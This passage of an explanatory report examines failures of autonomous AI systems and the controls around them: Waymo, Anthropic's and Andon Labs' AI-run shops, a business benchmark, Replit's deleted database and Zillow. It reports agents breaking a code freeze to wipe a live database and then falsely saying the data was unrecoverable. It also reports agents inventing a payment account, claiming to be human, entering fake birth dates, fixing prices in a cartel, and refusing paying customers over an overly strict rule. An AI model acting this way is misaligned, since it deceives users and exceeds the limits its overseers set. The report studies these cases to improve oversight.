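On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that incidents involving its cars in construction zones had caused no injuries or collisions. It also stopped freeway rides in its other cities but kept testing there with specialists behind the wheel, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026).

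Waymo's average can be accurate and the state's ban still justified, because cars that are very safe on average can be unsafe in a rare situation. Suppose that 27,000 of the 270 million miles went through freeway work zones. At four injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have had about 0.1 crashes over that distance. If Waymo's cars were ten times as dangerous there, they would have had about one, which nobody would notice among 194.

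Crash rates also leave out near misses. If three cars drive into a closed lane and nobody gets hurt, the count doesn't change, even though the same mistake could have killed a worker standing there.

Waymo can easily enforce a limit such as "stay off freeways" because its maps show which roads are freeways. "Stay out of closed lanes" is much harder to enforce because a closure can appear overnight, and the car can apply the limit only if it recognises the cones and signs itself. California's ban in effect replaced a rule that the cars couldn't follow reliably with one that they can.

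Waymo has had similar trouble with other unusual conditions. It recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 after some passed school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing. In May 2026 it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were driving into flooded streets.

### A shop run by Claude

In 2025, in an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose what to stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, restocked the shelves and played the part of the wholesaler.

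Claudius lost money. Anthropic reports that staff asked for tungsten cubes as a joke, and that the agent sold them at a loss because it quoted prices without checking what they cost. It gave discount codes to people who argued for them, and it gave some items away. But when someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15, it only promised to keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It also spent a night and a morning claiming to be a person, and promised to deliver products wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

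A spending cap would have done little to prevent these losses, because many came from selling too cheaply. A hard limit in the checkout software could have blocked any sale below cost. Customers could still have persuaded the agent to promise such a price, but the sale would not have gone through.

For the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models, showed the agent what each item had cost, and had it research prices and delivery times before making an offer. The agent still couldn't pay for anything itself, so a person checked every purchase. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a loss became rare and counts the required research among the most useful changes.

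Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as the shop's chief executive, to approve financial decisions and stop the discounts. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these gave up all the revenue from a sale, while a discount gave up only part. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite its chief executive. Seymour Cash ran on the same underlying model as the agent it supervised, so it shared many of that agent's weaknesses.

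In one case, an engineer proposed that the shop agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. That employee had no formal role in approving the deal and happened to see the conversation.

Anthropic's staff grew tired of tricking the shop, so the company let Wall Street Journal reporters try. The agent there started with $1,000 and went broke after buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

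Andon Labs had seven such vending machines running at technology companies by August 2025, with total sales of over $14,000. None had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs staff often stepped in. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes an agent that ran a "happy hour" in which everything cost $1. It agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck at that price, and sold one customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. The agent estimated that the goods it had promised would cost about $493,000, against $40 of revenue. It then asked Andon Labs for advice and cancelled the orders, so most of the losses never occurred. A real business might have had to argue in court that its customers should have recognised the mistake.

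### The newest shops

Andon Labs has since tried larger businesses. In April 2026 it gave an agent built on Google's Gemini a budget of $21,000 to run a café in Stockholm. By mid-May the café had taken in $5,700, while the agent had spent over $16,000, partly on setup. Its orders included 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*).

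According to Andon Labs, the agent repeated orders because the earlier ones had dropped out of the text the model could take into account. Purchasing software that lost its record of outstanding orders would fail in a similar way. An ordinary stock database that the agent had to consult before every order would be an inexpensive fix. It wouldn't have helped with the tomatoes, which the café never needed.

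Luna, a Claude agent, manages a shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs gave it $100,000 and a corporate credit card, and signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). By September the money was down to $60,000. If the rent comes out of the same budget, five months of it would account for $37,500 of the $40,000 drop. Still, the shop probably wasn't doing well, since a reporter who visited on a sunny weekday afternoon found no other customers.

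Accounts differ on how much the agent decides. Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, told Fortune (2026) that the company's businesses have no human "decision-makers". But a reporter for SFGate, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), wrote that people still had to rubber-stamp Luna's decisions.

Employees can also act as an informal check. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to remove it. The clerk, who said it was "almost like I'm running the store", also ignored some requests that would have meant leaving the sales floor.

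In August, Luna, an AI store manager, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna first needed a reminder of a policy it had written itself. According to Fortune, Andon Labs formally employs the staff and has written that, "for now", nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone. Dismissing someone with that record may well be reasonable, but an agent that loses track of its own rules could easily treat the next late worker differently.

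The latest test began on 30 November 2026. Three models each started five online businesses with $1,000 per business and ran them for 77 hours, and all 15 businesses lost money. The table combines the results for each business from Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* with the model names from Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026).

| Model | Sales | Average loss | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
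|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 | $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 | $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 | $311 |

Astra ranked first because it spent little on advertising and sold nothing. It applied a 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Claude's highest-revenue business, which sold funeral programmes, also lost the most money. Three days is too short to judge a new business, and with only five businesses per model, the ranking could easily change in another run. The losses exclude the cost of running the models.

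The result is more encouraging as a test of limits. No business lost much more than half its starting money, and the total loss was $2,742 out of $15,000. But a budget can't prevent harm that doesn't cost the business money. Gemini promised customers things it didn't yet have and twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, while Claude refused to enter a false one.

A more profitable agent may also cause more of this kind of harm. In an earlier simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on average. When it competed with other agents, it organised a cartel to fix prices. A real shop that did this would probably break the law, but its accounts would show strong profits, so the offence could go unnoticed until somebody investigated.

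### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit and describing the project in public posts. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was not to change anything without permission, but it ran a command that wiped the app's live database. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

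The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the data was impossible. Lemkin tried anyway and recovered it. This second error could have done as much damage as the first, since a user who believed the agent might have given up on the data. People should get that information from the backup system. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", which many headlines repeated, but a language model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of its cause.

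Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote that the deletion was unacceptable and "should never be possible". Replit began separating the agents' development databases from live ones, and promised a mode that would let the agent discuss plans without changing anything.

The freeze was only an instruction to the model, and no hard limit blocked its access to live data. If Replit had already separated the test and live databases, the same command would have destroyed only test data. The backup worked, so the loss was not permanent.

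### Zillow's home buying

Zillow, an American property website, used to buy homes from their owners, make small repairs and resell them. From February 2021, it used its software's estimate of a home's value as an opening cash offer for some homes. Zillow set the final price after evaluating the home, so the software was less autonomous than a system that sends orders straight to a supplier.

Zillow announced in its third-quarter results on 2 November 2021 that it would close its home-buying business. It had bought 9,680 homes in the quarter and sold 3,032. It reduced the recorded value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get back, and it planned to cut about a quarter of its staff. Rich Barton, then the chief executive, said home prices were far harder to forecast than the company had expected.

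The write-down comes to about $31,000 for each home bought that quarter. A company can survive overpaying by that much for one house, but Zillow's errors weren't independent. A forecast that is too high for one house is probably too high for others in the same city. Sellers also had every reason, like Walmart's suppliers, to accept a generous offer quickly and turn down a low one, so the homes Zillow bought would tend to be the ones it had overvalued.

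Zillow needed a tighter limit on the total value of its unsold homes, and an automatic stop on buying when resale prices began to fall short of the forecasts. Limiting the price of each home or inspecting each one more closely would not have solved the problem, since every purchase could look reasonable by itself. Zillow stopped signing new contracts in October, citing a backlog of repairs, but it still had to complete purchases it had already agreed to. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on those homes.

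Zillow's account doesn't separate the software's errors from managers' decision to buy so many homes so quickly. Either more accurate forecasts or slower buying would have reduced the loss.

### Four kinds of failure

| Kind of failure | Example | What went wrong with the control |
|---|---|---|
| An error within the limits | The café's 3,000 gloves | Missing: nothing compared a new order with earlier ones |
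| Limits drawn wrongly | Waymo on freeways, Zillow's stock of homes | Misplaced: the limits allowed conditions or totals that the software couldn't handle |
| A bad action approved | The shop's onion contract | Ineffective: the reviewing model had the same gaps as the executor |
| An action outside what was authorised | Replit's deleted database | Missing: only an instruction stood in the way |

The cases discussed earlier fall into the same categories. Amazon's failure to predict demand for clear backpacks was an error within the system's limits. Knight Capital's router sent millions of orders that nobody had authorised. If Cigna's denials were wrong, its reviewers approved bad actions in their 1.2-second reviews.

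After any accident, someone can think of a rule that would have prevented it, so it can be hard to tell whether the system made an error within its limits or the limits were badly drawn. A fair test is whether a sensible person would have written the rule beforehand. Most shopkeepers would forbid selling a Cybertruck for $1 if asked, but few would think to forbid buying canned tomatoes.

Different kinds of failure need different remedies. A lower spending cap would not have saved Lemkin's database, and Zillow could have hired more people to check individual homes and still bought too many. An approval gate is most useful for errors made within the limits, if the reviewer has information the executor lacks. Seymour Cash had no such information, unlike the employee who knew about the onion law.

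These examples can't show which kind of failure is most common, because a purchasing department that orders too many gloves, for instance, has no reason to make that public. These cases became public because Lemkin posted about the deletion, Zillow had to inform its shareholders, and Andon Labs runs its shops partly to find and publish their mistakes.

### How often people step in

Surveys cover more ordinary deployments, but they mostly don't measure safety. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 people who work on agents and studied 20 deployments through interviews. It found that 68% of the agents in use take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 74% rely mainly on people to evaluate their work. Practitioners named reliability as their biggest challenge.

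The 68% describes how long agents run before a person gets involved, not how often that person corrects anything. An agent that stops after eight steps counts the same whether its user checks every figure or accepts the result unread. The survey also relies on developers' reports, whereas Anthropic counted interruptions of Claude Code in its own usage data. Still, the survey suggests that most companies let their agents run only briefly before a person gets involved, so a good safety record for these agents would be little evidence about the safety of agents that run for days.

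Stanford's Digital Economy Lab studied 51 deployments for *The Enterprise AI Playbook* (2026). Companies reported larger productivity gains where people handled only exceptions than where they approved every output. That is expected, since reviews take time. But companies are also more likely to drop universal approval for easy, repetitive work, where AI may save the most time anyway. A company therefore can't use the comparison to predict how much it would gain by removing approvals from a harder task, or how many more mistakes would get through.

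The study also deliberately chose successful deployments, so it can't provide a failure rate. Its sample would look the same whether the 51 successes came from 60 attempts or 600. The study can still help a company see how others organised the work.

### Missing denominators

Calculating an error rate requires the number of errors and the number of actions, but published accounts often give only the number of errors. Suppose two companies each report that their AI system made three serious ordering mistakes in a year. If one system placed 3,000 orders and the other placed 3 million, the first system's error rate is 1,000 times the second's.

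Accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more of them on the road, but the crash rate per million miles has been falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Someone who saw only the number of accidents could wrongly conclude that the cars were getting worse.

Incident lists for agents also leave out the total number of sessions, so they can't show how often agents fail. The 290 reports of agents mishandling files, described earlier, help identify what goes wrong, but they would be alarming if they came from 10,000 sessions and reassuring if they came from a billion. Many accidents also never reach such a list, so even the count of errors is a minimum.

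Companies that look harder for errors find more of them. If a wholesaler audits a random 1% of its orders and finds three bad ones, it probably has about 300. A competitor that audits nothing can truthfully report no known errors. An error count is therefore hard to interpret unless the company also publishes how many actions it checked and how it chose them.

Near misses are even harder to count, because a bad order that a buyer rejects leaves no loss in the accounts. Andon Labs published one in which a customer pretended to have $1 million to spend on new algorithms, and its vending machine agent drafted a licensing enquiry to MIT. The email failed human review and wasn't sent. One such case isn't enough to calculate a catch rate without the number of bad emails that went out.

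Companies could publish all of this without revealing much about their customers. A purchasing executor's log already contains the number of orders, and a random audit could estimate how many were bad. But a company that published these figures voluntarily would invite criticism, while competitors that published nothing would appear to have made no errors. IIHS could check Waymo's safety record independently because federal rules had already made the crash data available. No comparable rule requires wholesalers to report purchasing errors such as an order for 328 cases of unwanted tomatoes.
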